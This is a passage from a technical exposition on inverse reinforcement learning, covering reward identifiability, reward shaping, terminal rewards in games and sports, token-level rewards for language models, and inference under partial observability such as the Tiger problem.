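The cancellation above does not involve the transition probabilities, so a reward with shaping defined on transitions is safe to use in an environment with different dynamics. Averaging the shaping into a reward on states and actions removes this guarantee, because the average depends on the old transition probabilities.

Suppose the technician reverses the motor in the two-square corridor, so that "right" now puts the robot on square 1. Written on transitions, the charger reward plus shaping pays 0.9 for every step that ends on square 2, however the robot got there. Written on states and actions, it is the command reward. A learner that plans from square 1 with each version, without the entropy bonus, gets the following results:

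| Reward used for planning | Best command | True total collected |
|---|---|---|
| Charger reward | Left | 9 |
| Shaped reward on transitions | Left | 9 |
| Shaped reward on states and actions | Right | 0 |

Much smaller changes can do the same damage if the potential is large. If square 2 has a potential of −2,000, the averaged reward is −1,800 for "right" on square 1, 201 for "right" on square 2, 2,001 for "left" on square 2, and 0 for "left" on square 1. This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly, and in the original corridor it correctly values the walk to the charger at $-1{,}800+0.9\times2{,}010=9$. Now suppose a wet patch on square 1 makes "right" fail once in a hundred tries. When it fails, the learner still receives −1,800 but stays on square 1 and misses the rewards on square 2 that would offset it. The learner therefore values the walk at about −9 and stays on square 1,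 although the walk is still worth about 9 under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can always happen. Their measure of how differently two rewards rank policies runs from 0 to 1. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some two rewards that fit a given policy are at the maximum distance of 1. This is a worst-case result, and few learners would choose a reward of −1,800. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner that looks for simple rewards can do better if the true reward is probably simple. But that does not help a learner choose between the charger reward and the command reward, since each has two equal non-zero entries.

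They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, and here even shaping on transitions can mislead. If square 2 has a potential of 20, the shaped reward is 18 for moving to the charger, −1 for each step spent there and −19 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the charger and staying is worth $18-9=9$, as it should be. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth $18-99=-81$, so a learner that gives more weight to future rewards would avoid the charger. This matters when a robot learns from people, because its designer may want it to plan further ahead than they do.

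### Observing the same reward in different conditions

The two rewards predict different behaviour as soon as conditions change. These are the chances that the robot gives the command "right", assuming it knows about the change:

| Conditions | Charger reward | Command reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 71% | 71% |
| Motor reversed | 29% | 71% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 62% | 71% |
| Last step before a deadline | 50% | 71% |

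Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. The condition concerns changes to the reward that have no effect on behaviour. Any such change is shaping in the first environment and must also be shaping in the second. The pair is different enough if only constants can be both. Formally, with tildes for the second environment, the equations

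$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a,s')\,\tilde w(s')\qquad\text{for all } s,a$$

must have no solution in which both $w$ and $\tilde w$ vary from state to state.

In the two-square corridor, reversing the motor passes this test. Let $d=w(2)-w(1)$ and $\tilde d=\tilde w(2)-\tilde w(1)$. Comparing the two squares under the same command gives $d=\tilde d$, and comparing the two commands on the same square gives $d=-\tilde d$, so both are zero. Changing only the discount factor also passes, because the second comparison then gives $\gamma d=\tilde\gamma\tilde d$, which together with $d=\tilde d$ again makes both zero.

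Even a 1% chance that "right" fails passes the test, but a learner could hardly use it. The demonstrator would then choose "right" 70.9% of the time under the charger reward and 71.1% under the command reward. The learner would have to watch about 240,000 steps before that gap reached two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that in such cases, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward. Designers should therefore look for environments that change the demonstrator's behaviour a lot.

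A deadline can provide the variation within a single environment. On the last step the robot has no future to consider, so any preference between commands must come from their immediate rewards. One step earlier, the values of the squares also affect its preferences. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kuno Kim and colleagues, show when this determines the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the robot can stay at its starting state and reach every state within $d$ steps, a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough, so the two-square corridor needs only two. The learner must know any reward given at the end and see many episodes. The reward must also stay the same from step to step, because otherwise the learner can again choose any value function.

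### Restricting the form of the reward

A learner with only one environment has to assume something about the reward. The most common assumption is that it depends only on the state. The learner can then compare each action $a$ with a fixed action $a_0$, and the reward drops out:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s,a,s')-T(s,a_0,s')\big)\,u(s')$$

In the two-square corridor, comparing the actions right and left gives 0.9 on the left-hand side of the equation, so $u(2)-u(1)=1$. Substituting this into the formula for $R_u$ gives the charger reward plus a constant.

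The equations have a unique solution, up to a constant, if only constant functions of the next state have the same average under every action. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the linking condition from adversarial IRL. A knight on a chessboard doesn't meet it, because every move changes the colour of its square. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one doesn't change the knight's behaviour, since the gain on a white square cancels the discounted loss on the black square that follows. The learner therefore can't tell how much more rewarding one colour is than the other. This ambiguity would disappear if the knight could also stay where it is.

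Fu and colleagues' adversarial method needed deterministic dynamics to recover the reward, but Cao and colleagues show that a learner that knows the transition probabilities can recover it even when actions have random outcomes. This works if all the states are linked and each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

The learner can partly test the state-only assumption. If the robot went right 71% of the time from square 1 but 60% from square 2, no state-only reward could explain the difference, because each command leads to the same square from either starting square. But a robot with the command reward would pass this test, and the learner would confidently infer the charger reward instead.

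Economists usually assume an anchor action instead. If action $a_s$ has a reward of zero in state $s$, the formula for $R_u$ becomes an equation for the value function alone:

$$u(s)=-\alpha\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a_s,s')\,u(s')$$

This has one solution, because discounting makes repeated substitution converge. Suppose the learner assumes that the reward for "left" is always zero. The robot goes left 29% of the time and $-\log 0.29$ is about 1.24, so both squares have a value of 12.4. Substituting this value into $R_u$ gives 0.9 for "right" and 0 for "left", which is the command reward.

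The learner can also use a reference policy that mixes actions, if the expected reward under this policy is known to be zero in every state. It averages the equation over the mixture and solves it in the same way. With a fifty-fifty mixture of commands, the result is 0.45 for "right" and −0.45 for "left". These values equal the command reward minus a constant.

So the same perfect data yield the charger reward under one standard assumption and the command reward under another. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which policies the model can fit. That is true in the original corridor, but once the motor is reversed, a wrong anchor leads to wrong predictions, as Rawat and Rust warn.

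### Rewards that change over time

The ambiguity is much larger if the reward can change from one step to the next, as when a driver cares first about speed and later about finding a parking space. Perfect behaviour then leaves one number free for each state at each time step, which makes 20 over ten steps in the two-square corridor. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows the choice of reward with one of two priors.

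The first prior is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, looking for the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It then does the same for the time before that stretch, and repeats until it reaches the beginning. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest possible number of changes, and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

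The second prior is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the learner does not know in advance. A matrix whose columns each contain the rewards for one time step therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues replace it with a convex approximation that standard solvers can handle.

Both priors make the answer easier to interpret, and on small grids the recovered rewards transferred better than those from existing methods. But neither prior guarantees a unique answer, because several rewards may need the same number of changes, in which case the algorithm picks one of them.

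### Keeping all the rewards that fit

A learner with no good reason to choose one reward can keep the whole feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule then chooses the plan whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for a particular use.

If the two-square learner has narrowed the candidates to the charger reward and the command reward, the uninformativeness is zero in the original corridor, since always going right is best under both. With the motor reversed, always going left earns 9 under the charger reward and nothing under the command reward, while always going right earns nothing under the charger reward and 9 under the command reward. The learner's best option is then to toss a coin at the start to choose a direction, which gives a worst-case loss of 4.5.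 A designer can use this figure to decide whether to collect more evidence before using the robot.

The same rule can select a reward instead of a plan. It then selects the centre of the feasible set, which is the point whose greatest distance from any reward in the set is smallest. The centre may lie outside the set. If $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$ are the only candidates in the three-square corridor, the centre is $(0.4,0,1)$. The learner knows this reward is wrong because it is not one of the candidates, but the error is at most 0.4.

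Worst-case plans can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore minimise the average loss over the feasible set. An average needs a prior, and the obvious choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, turns out to favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the size of the values and advantages, which gives every policy the same weight. To minimise the average loss, the learner then only has to plan with the average reward, or centroid. After rescaling, the centroids have simple formulas:

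| Model of the demonstrator | Centroid |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the others, in states the demonstrator visits |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)$ |

The formula for maximum causal entropy follows from Cao and colleagues' theorem. The prior weights positive and negative values equally, so the free function $u$ averages to zero and only $\log\pi$ remains. $\log\pi$ is the advantage function that adversarial IRL returns when its reward is unrestricted. In the two-square corridor, it equals the command reward minus a constant.

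In the original environment, a learner that plans with the centroid does as well as one that plans with the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli also tested this learner on a 10-by-10 grid after reversing the direction of every movement command. In the squares the demonstrator had visited, the learner mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's commands, which now moved it the opposite way. This is correct if the demonstrator's reward was for the commands themselves, but if it was for reaching a place, the learner has made the same mistake as a copied policy.

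## When the only reward is winning or losing

The corridor robot gets a reward at every step it spends on the charger, but a chess player gets a reward only when the game ends. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A reward that comes only at the end of an episode is called a terminal reward.

When the reward comes only at the end of a game, it is hard both to learn to win and to infer a player's goals. An agent learning to win knows the reward, but after losing a forty-move game it has to work out which of its moves were bad. An observer trying to infer a player's goals can see the moves but learns little from the result about why the player chose any one of them. Demonstrations help much more with learning to win than with inferring goals.

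Peng, Xing and Cao (2020), in *Hybrid Learning for Multi-agent Cooperation with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, showed that even weak demonstrations can help an agent learn to win. They used a simulator of small battles from the game StarCraft. They supplied the reward, so the learner did not have to infer it. The reward was the change in the units' health, which stayed at zero while the units only moved. The demonstrations came from two simple rules, "attack the closest enemy" and "attack the weakest enemy". A network first learned to predict how a battle would turn out if every unit kept following its rule. The learner then went through the units in turn, gave each the action with the best predicted result, and trained the units' own policies on these choices. The average win rate was 0.80, compared with 0.19 for the demonstrations and 0.57 for competing methods.

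### A reward for every move

Let $W(s)$ be a player's probability of winning from position $s$, with a draw counted as half a win. Imagine a player who does not care about the result as such but enjoys every improvement in $W$ and dislikes every decline. At the end of the game $W$ equals the result $z$, which is 1, 0.5 or 0. Without discounting, this player's total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(W(s_{t+1})-W(s_t)\big)=W(s_T)-W(s_0)=z-W(s_0)$$

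The intermediate values cancel because this is potential-based shaping with $W$ as the potential and a discount factor of 1. This player therefore makes the same moves as one who only wants to win, and no number of games would let an observer distinguish the two.

The potential does not even have to be accurate. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* distinguishes the value of a position if humans play on from its value under the best possible play. It estimates human play by cloning a large collection of human games and the best play with the chess engine Stockfish. Suppose the two values develop as follows in a game that the player wins, where each row includes the opponent's reply:

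| Move | Value with human play | Change | Value with best play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | +0.50 | | +0.50 |

The two columns credit different moves but have the same total. A potential based on the number of pieces on the board would also give this total, as long as it started at 0.50 and switched to the actual result at the end.

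If the players knew that the game would end after the third move with no result, the player who only wants to win would have no reason to prefer one move to another, while the player who enjoys improving $W$ would play as before.

Discounting can also make the two players choose differently. Suppose $W$ is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99 per move. A quick attack wins 60% of the time and takes 10 moves, while a slow plan wins 90% of the time and takes 100 moves. The player who only wants to win chooses the attack, because it is worth $0.6\times0.99^{9}=0.55$ and the slow plan is worth $0.9\times0.99^{99}=0.33$. The other player chooses the slow plan, because it brings an immediate gain of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the attack, and later changes in $W$ average out to zero.

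### How little one move reveals

Most moves hardly change the probability of winning. Suppose that two moves differ by 0.01 and that the player is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=10$. The player then chooses the better move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\times0.01}}=52.5\%$$

An observer who sees the same position $n$ times can estimate this percentage with a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$. The preference stands out from an even split by two standard errors only if $1/\sqrt n$ is at most 0.025, which takes about 1,600 repeats.

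| Difference in win probability | Better move chosen | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 50.25% | 160,000 |

After the opening, few chess positions occur even twice. A learner can instead combine evidence from 1,600 different positions, but only if it already knows which move is better in each one. This requires calculating win probabilities to within a hundredth, which the learner can do only if it is very good at chess.

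The reward is hard to recover even when the expert plays flawlessly. If the reward depends only on winning or losing and is not discounted, every move that keeps a certain win is equally good. The player's choice among those moves therefore contains no information about the desire to win, though it may reflect a preference for short or elegant games.

Even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the margin between the best action and the others matters because the learner usually must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that under the true reward, the best action beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The estimates must be accurate enough that their errors do not obscure this margin, so a smaller margin requires more samples. In simulations with continuous states, *Inverse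 Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) also found that the margin strongly affects how many samples the learner needs.

### Matching the win rate

Apprenticeship learning does not need the reward, but it has a different problem when winning is the only feature. The feature count is then the win rate, so any policy that wins as often as the expert counts as a perfect match, whatever moves it makes.

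Suppose the expert wins 60% of games and the learner starts with random moves, which win 2%. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm subtracts the learner's win rate from the expert's and gives winning a weight of 0.58. It must then find the best policy for that weight, which means learning to play as well as possible from the win–loss reward alone, with no help from the demonstrations. If the resulting policy wins 95% of games, the algorithm matches the expert by using that policy in 62% of games and moving at random in the other 38%.

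A learner that is already rewarded for winning doesn't need to lower its win rate in this way. It can try to win as often as possible, which doesn't require an expert. The expert's moves contain far more information than the win rate, but a learner whose only feature is winning or losing discards the rest.

### Mistaking means for ends

A learner can use more of this information if it has features for what happens during the game, such as captured pieces or occupied territory. But it may then infer that the player wants these things for their own sake.

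*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a browser game in which players touch targets that appear at random. Every target is worth one point. If an expert always goes for nearby targets first because they are quicker to reach, IRL will give nearby targets a high reward and distant ones a low reward, even though their points are equal. These learned rewards would be misleading as a description of what the experts wanted, but the researchers used them as information about the experts' strategy. They changed how the targets were filled in to guide new players, which improved the players' expected performance.

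A learner that plans ahead should be able to tell that a capture is useful only because it helps to win, but it can fail to do so if it discounts future rewards too much. Suppose a capture raises the probability of winning by 0.2 and the game will last another 40 moves. A player with $\beta=10$ who does not discount chooses the capture over the alternative 88% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values the higher chance of winning at only $0.2\times0.9^{40}=0.003$, and predicts that the player will choose the capture 51% of the time. To explain why the player captures 88% of the time, the learner has to add a reward of about 0.2 for the capture itself.

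An agent that plans with this reward may take pieces when it should be attacking the king. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) warn that an agent given a point for every captured piece may learn to capture as many as possible and still lose.

Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) describe the same risk in military simulations in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK Ministry of Defence. Casualties and territory provide a running score, but a commander may have to accept heavy losses to take an important position. Designers often combine these factors into victory points, and badly chosen points can produce implausible behaviour or discourage an agent from trying unfamiliar strategies. Even winning can be a poor proxy for the real aim, because human players sometimes gamble everything on the last turn, which would leave a real army exposed the next day. Goodman and colleagues expect AI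 agents to be especially prone to this.

### Signals that keep the goal and signals that change it

Games offer many intermediate signals. What matters is whether the extra rewards cancel by the end. If there is no discounting, the common choices compare as follows:

| Signal | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|
| Change in estimated win probability, with the true result as the final value | None, even if the estimates are poor |
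| Change in the balance of pieces, with the final balance subtracted at the end | None |
| A point for every capture | Capturing becomes a goal of its own |
| Estimated win probability in place of the result | The agent pursues whatever the estimator rates highly |

An outcome predictor's errors cancel if it only supplies a potential, but not if the agent treats its estimate as the final score. Peng and colleagues' learner chose actions by predicted value, and their proof that these choices improve on the demonstrations assumes the predictions are error-free. The learner's win rates suggest that the predictions were accurate enough in those battles.

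Huang and Ontañón tried to get the faster learning that intermediate rewards allow without changing the goal. They used µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. A main agent learned only from the real objective, which in full matches was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A helper agent learned from a shaped reward that gave 5 points for a win, 7 for each combat unit it produced, and smaller amounts for gathering resources, attacking and approaching the enemy. Both agents learned from the same games. The helper chose 95% of the actions at first, and its share then fell gradually, reaching zero in most versions.

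These are the average scores over ten runs, each measured by the real objective of the task:

| Training | Attacking | Building combat units | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objective only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, slow handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, slow handover, no updates from play without reward | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
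| Guidance, fast handover, no updates from play without reward | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |

In full matches, agents trained on the shaped reward often gathered resources and built units without defeating the opponent. In one recorded match, such an agent still had not won after 6,000 time steps, while a guided agent was about to win after 440. On the building task, the shaped reward led agents to harvest everything before producing any units.

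The best result was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the fast handover did no better in full matches than training only on wins and losses. The opponent was also a bot that moved mostly at random. So guidance can preserve the goal without teaching the agent how to reach it. AlphaStar's training also included extra rewards for following human strategies.

### Ice hockey and the missing goals

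In a real sport, researchers know the rules and have plenty of data, but the players' choices depend on much more than the next goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) applied maximum entropy IRL to 4.5 million events from 1,202 National Hockey League games in the 2018–19 season. Each state recorded the goal difference, the period, whether a team was short of players, which team had the puck and which of six regions the puck was in, and there were 27 types of action. The researchers learned the home team's reward by treating the away team's observed play as part of the environment, then did the reverse for the away team.

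Plain IRL failed to learn that goals matter. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of goals, which make up only a handful of the nearly 3,800 events per game in the data. Their discount factor of 0.9 may have added to the problem, since a goal 50 events away counts for only half a percent of its value.

Their solution was to add what everyone knows about hockey. They started from a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else, and changed the objective of the search to

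$$L(\theta)+\lambda\exp\big(-\tfrac12\|R_\theta-R_{\text{goal}}\|^2\big)$$

The first term measures how well the reward $R_\theta$ explains the play. The second is larger when $R_\theta$ is close to the goal reward, and $\lambda$, here 1, sets its weight. The researchers then computed policies from each reward and measured how badly they predicted real play, using the negative log-likelihood:

| Reward | Prediction error |
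|---|---|
| Goals only | 185.0 |
| Plain IRL | 53.9 |
| IRL with knowledge of goals | 49.5 |

The goal reward could fit badly even if the players wanted only goals. When a goal is far away, all the actions have nearly the same value, so a model that assumes noisy choices predicts almost random play. We therefore can't conclude from the first row that the players care about something other than goals.

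Luo and colleagues wanted to recover the reward so they could rank players. They scored each action by how much better it was than the team's average action in that situation, then added up each player's scores. Two earlier methods based on goals alone had 50 and 49 offensive players in their top 50, while the new method had 32 defencemen. Its scores also had the highest correlation with ten of fourteen standard statistics, including assists, though a method based on goals correlated better with goals (0.975 against 0.824 for offensive players).

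Some of this agreement probably reflects playing time. The scores are season totals, and for defensive players they correlated more strongly with the number of games played (0.959) than with any other statistic. Plain IRL did nearly as well as the version that was given information about goals, with correlations of 0.891 and 0.908 respectively with offensive players' points. A reward can therefore be useful for describing play without capturing the purpose of the game. The learned reward is best understood as a description of the situations that professional teams try to reach.

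The researcher's prior knowledge can also determine whether a learned reward is good enough to play with. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) tested this in a simple soccer game. An observer inferred the rewards from a match between two players, then used them to play against one of the players under changed conditions. Because one side's gain was the other's loss, learning one player's reward also gave the observer the other's. The researchers tried six priors, and the observer's win rate dropped sharply when the prior was weak.

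### What players want besides winning

Some players do not try to maximise their chance of winning, even when winning is the official aim. In American football, a team has four attempts to advance ten yards. Before the last attempt, the coach chooses whether to kick the ball away, try a kick for three points, or go for the remaining yards and risk losing possession. Statisticians have long found that coaches take this risk too rarely.

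*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an inverse problem. The researchers fixed the rewards for scoring and assumed that each coach maximises some quantile of the future value of the game. A coach who maximises the 0.3 quantile, for example, finds the value that 30% of outcomes fall below for each option, then picks the option where that value is highest. Lower quantiles mean more caution. For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to the recommendations of a model that maximises the probability of winning.

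In nine seasons of games, coaches were more cautious than the model in almost every situation, but they matched it when they were in the opponent's half and had less than a 5% chance of winning. This is good evidence that win probability alone does not explain their decisions, but it does not show what else influenced them. Either a dislike of risk or a fear of blame after a failed gamble would fit.

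The comparison also showed a weakness in the method. The model has the same objective everywhere on the field, yet the method inferred that it was more willing to take risks in the opponent's half. Part of the similar difference inferred for coaches may therefore come from the data rather than their preferences. Sandholtz and colleagues also found that several quantiles often fit equally well. Allowing separate risk preferences in three or more parts of the field made the answer severely ambiguous, because coaches have only three actions.

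World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, has no final victory at all. Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, studied records of more than 70,000 players over three years, taken every ten minutes. They defined five motives in advance:

| Motive | Measure | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild, a lasting group of players | 0.21 |
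| Teamwork | Recent visits to areas designed for group play | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the session and number of consecutive days played | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to areas where players fight each other | 0.10 |

For each motive, the researchers trained a neural network on the records to predict how much of that motive's reward a player could expect after each action. They then used a linear program to find the weights that minimized the gap in value between the players' actual choices and the best available ones. This approach needs no simulator of the game. But each of the five values is calculated for a player who pursues only one motive, so their sum only approximates the value of pursuing all five together. The researchers therefore trained a new network after finding the weights.

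The combined reward correctly predicted 56.5% of players' next moves between areas of the game, compared with 45.9% for advancement alone, so the extra motives help to explain behaviour. A standard classifier trained to copy the players' choices predicted 31.0% correctly, though a stronger classifier might have done better. The combined reward's weights are harder to interpret because they depend on each motive's units.

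In November 2008, an update raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the estimated weight of advancement rose steeply. This may have happened because players had ten new levels to gain, not because their tastes changed. If so, a reward that described their goals would have stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish intention from poor play. Someone who spends hundreds of hours on solo quests without advancing may enjoy the quests or may not know a faster way to advance.

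### A language model graded at the end of its answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and many training methods give it a single grade at the end. Dividing the credit among the tokens is the same problem as dividing the credit for a chess game among its moves.

The win-probability calculation carries over as well. Suppose demonstrators follow the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha=1$, no discounting, and a reward $G$ only at the end. Each token's log-probability is then the change in soft value that it brings, and the changes add up to

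$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=G-V^{\text{soft}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The last term is the same for every answer to the same question. A model that has learned to imitate the demonstrations therefore already contains a reward for every token that ranks whole answers as the grade does. Li and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to remove the value terms from their token rewards, so they don't have to estimate them.

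Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, object to rewarding only the complete text, since people can often say which part of an answer they liked. Their Bayesian method estimates a reward distribution after every token. With GPT-2, its gains over the usual model of human comparisons were modest. It picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time instead of 69.4% on a helpfulness dataset, and 70.3% instead of 70.0% on a harmlessness dataset. When the researchers used rewards from the two methods to train a larger model, 97% of the helpfulness comparisons ended in a tie. One part of their method's training still compares answers only by the reward at the last token, so it keeps some of the assumption they criticise.

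If no program can check the answers, demonstrations can help to supply the grade. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one model learns to write answers like an expert's while a critic learns to tell the two apart, and both reason before they respond. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also trains a critic, and compares rewards at the end of the answer, every 15 tokens and at every token. The end-only reward worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. These are the shares of school maths problems that two of the models solved:

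| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| Every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 87.8% |
| Every token | 38.4% | 89.6% |

The researchers blame the collapse in the first column on mistakes by the critic, which has many more chances to mislead the model when it scores every token. During training, the learned reward sometimes rose while the answers got no better. But the experiment did not really test whether credit for individual tokens helps, because the training method averaged the rewards over each answer and gave every token the same credit. The critic also learned partly from whether an answer's final result matched the expert's, so it had information about outcomes as well as style.

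Scores for individual tokens were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers took correct solutions, inserted one error into each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best of three models, that drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

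## When the demonstrator or the learner sees only part of the state

In most settings, the demonstrator or the learner lacks some information about the state, and the consequences depend on which one does. A demonstrator who does not know the true state acts on a belief about it, and the learner may mistake that belief for a preference. A learner that lacks information the demonstrator had may mistake a sensible choice for an error. Such a learner can also be poorly taught by a demonstrator who sees everything, because the demonstrations never show how to gather the information it lacks.

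### Listening for the tiger

Tiger is a standard test problem for planning under partial observability. An agent faces two closed doors, with a prize behind one and a tiger behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening either door starts a new game, in which the tiger is again equally likely to be on either side.

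If the first sound comes from the left, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}=0.97$$

while a sound from the right would cancel the first and return the belief to 0.5.

| Sounds from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
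| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Three | 0.995 | 9.4 |

With the discount factor of 0.75 that Choi and Kim use, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two sounds and then open the other door. Waiting for a third sound is not worth the delay and the added penalty for listening.

Suppose an observer can see the tiger and assumes that the expert can too. Listening does not move the tiger, and every new game is worth the same, so an informed expert would have no reason to listen unless listening were itself rewarding. But this expert listens 2.7 times on average before opening a door. Of all its actions, 73% are listening, 26% are opening the prize door and 0.8% are opening the tiger's door. An observer who fits the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha=1$ concludes that the reward for listening is 1.0 higher than the reward for the prize, which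 is only 3.5 higher than the reward for the tiger. An observer who assumes that the expert never makes a mistake does even worse, because an informed expert who sometimes takes each of the three actions must be indifferent between them, so only a trivial reward fits.

A learner that knows how well the expert hears can avoid this mistake by working out the expert's belief after each sound. A wide range of rewards would still explain the expert's behaviour. Even if the learner already knows the penalty for listening and the value of the prize, it can infer from the expert's policy only that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is between about 34 and 164. If the penalty were smaller, the expert would open a door after one sound, and if it were larger, the expert would wait until it had heard three more sounds from one side than from the other.

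### Comparing policies over beliefs

Ng and Russell's test for optimality compares the expert's policy with its alternatives. A corridor with three squares and two actions has only eight deterministic policies, so a learner could list them all. A policy for a partially observed problem assigns an action to every belief. Beliefs form a continuum, so there are infinitely many policies. To compare even two of them, the learner would have to check their values at every belief.

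Choi and Kim reduced this to a finite problem by representing the expert's policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation has an arrow to the next node. The Tiger expert needs five nodes, three for listening (no lead, left ahead by one, right ahead by one) and two for opening a door. The learner samples the beliefs the expert reaches at each node and requires that no alternative has a higher value at those beliefs. These conditions are linear in the reward, so the learner can again use linear programming to look for a sparse reward with wide margins.

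Choi and Kim proposed three sets of alternatives. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of nodes, $A$ the number of actions and $Z$ the number of observations.

1. The Q-function set changes one node's action and all its arrows for a single step, then returns to the expert's controller. This gives $N\cdot A\cdot N^{Z}$ alternatives.
2. The dynamic programming set contains one new node for every combination of an action and arrows, which gives $A\cdot N^{Z}$. If a controller is not optimal, at least one of these nodes improves on it at some belief.
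3. The witness set changes only one arrow at a time, which gives at most $N^2Z$ alternatives if the expert uses every action. The name comes from a theorem by which any useful missing node implies that some single-arrow change is an improvement. For each action that the expert never takes, the learner must still add every combination of arrows.

| Problem | Q-function | Dynamic programming | Witness |
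|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |
| Heaven/Hell | $4.63\times10^{15}$ | $2.57\times10^{14}$ | 3,260 |

In Heaven/Hell, an agent has to reach one of two places without knowing which is heaven (a reward of 1) and which is hell (a penalty of 1). It can first visit a priest who knows which is which. The expert's controller has 18 nodes and there are 11 observations, so the sizes of the first two sets include the factor $18^{11}$, which makes them far too large to use. With the witness set, the learner found a reward in about six seconds.

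That reward led to a policy as good as the expert's, but it was not the true reward. It gave a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's direction, including the steps towards the priest. The expert visited the priest only for information, but an agent with this reward would still have a reason to go there even if it already knew where heaven was.

In the Rock Sample problem, the expert's policy was optimal under the learned reward, but the planner still returned a bad policy. A rover checks three rocks from a distance with a noisy sensor, gaining 10 for sampling a good rock and losing 10 for a bad one. The planner's policy was also optimal under the learned reward, but under the true reward it was worth 13.42 less than the expert's, which was worth 21.11. Choi and Kim suggest that the preference for wide margins and sparse rewards picked the wrong reward from the many that fit.

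They also warn against judging a learned reward by how close its numbers are to the true ones. Their example compares three rewards for Tiger:

| Reward | Listen | Prize | Tiger | Distance from the true reward | True value of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| First candidate | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Second candidate | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

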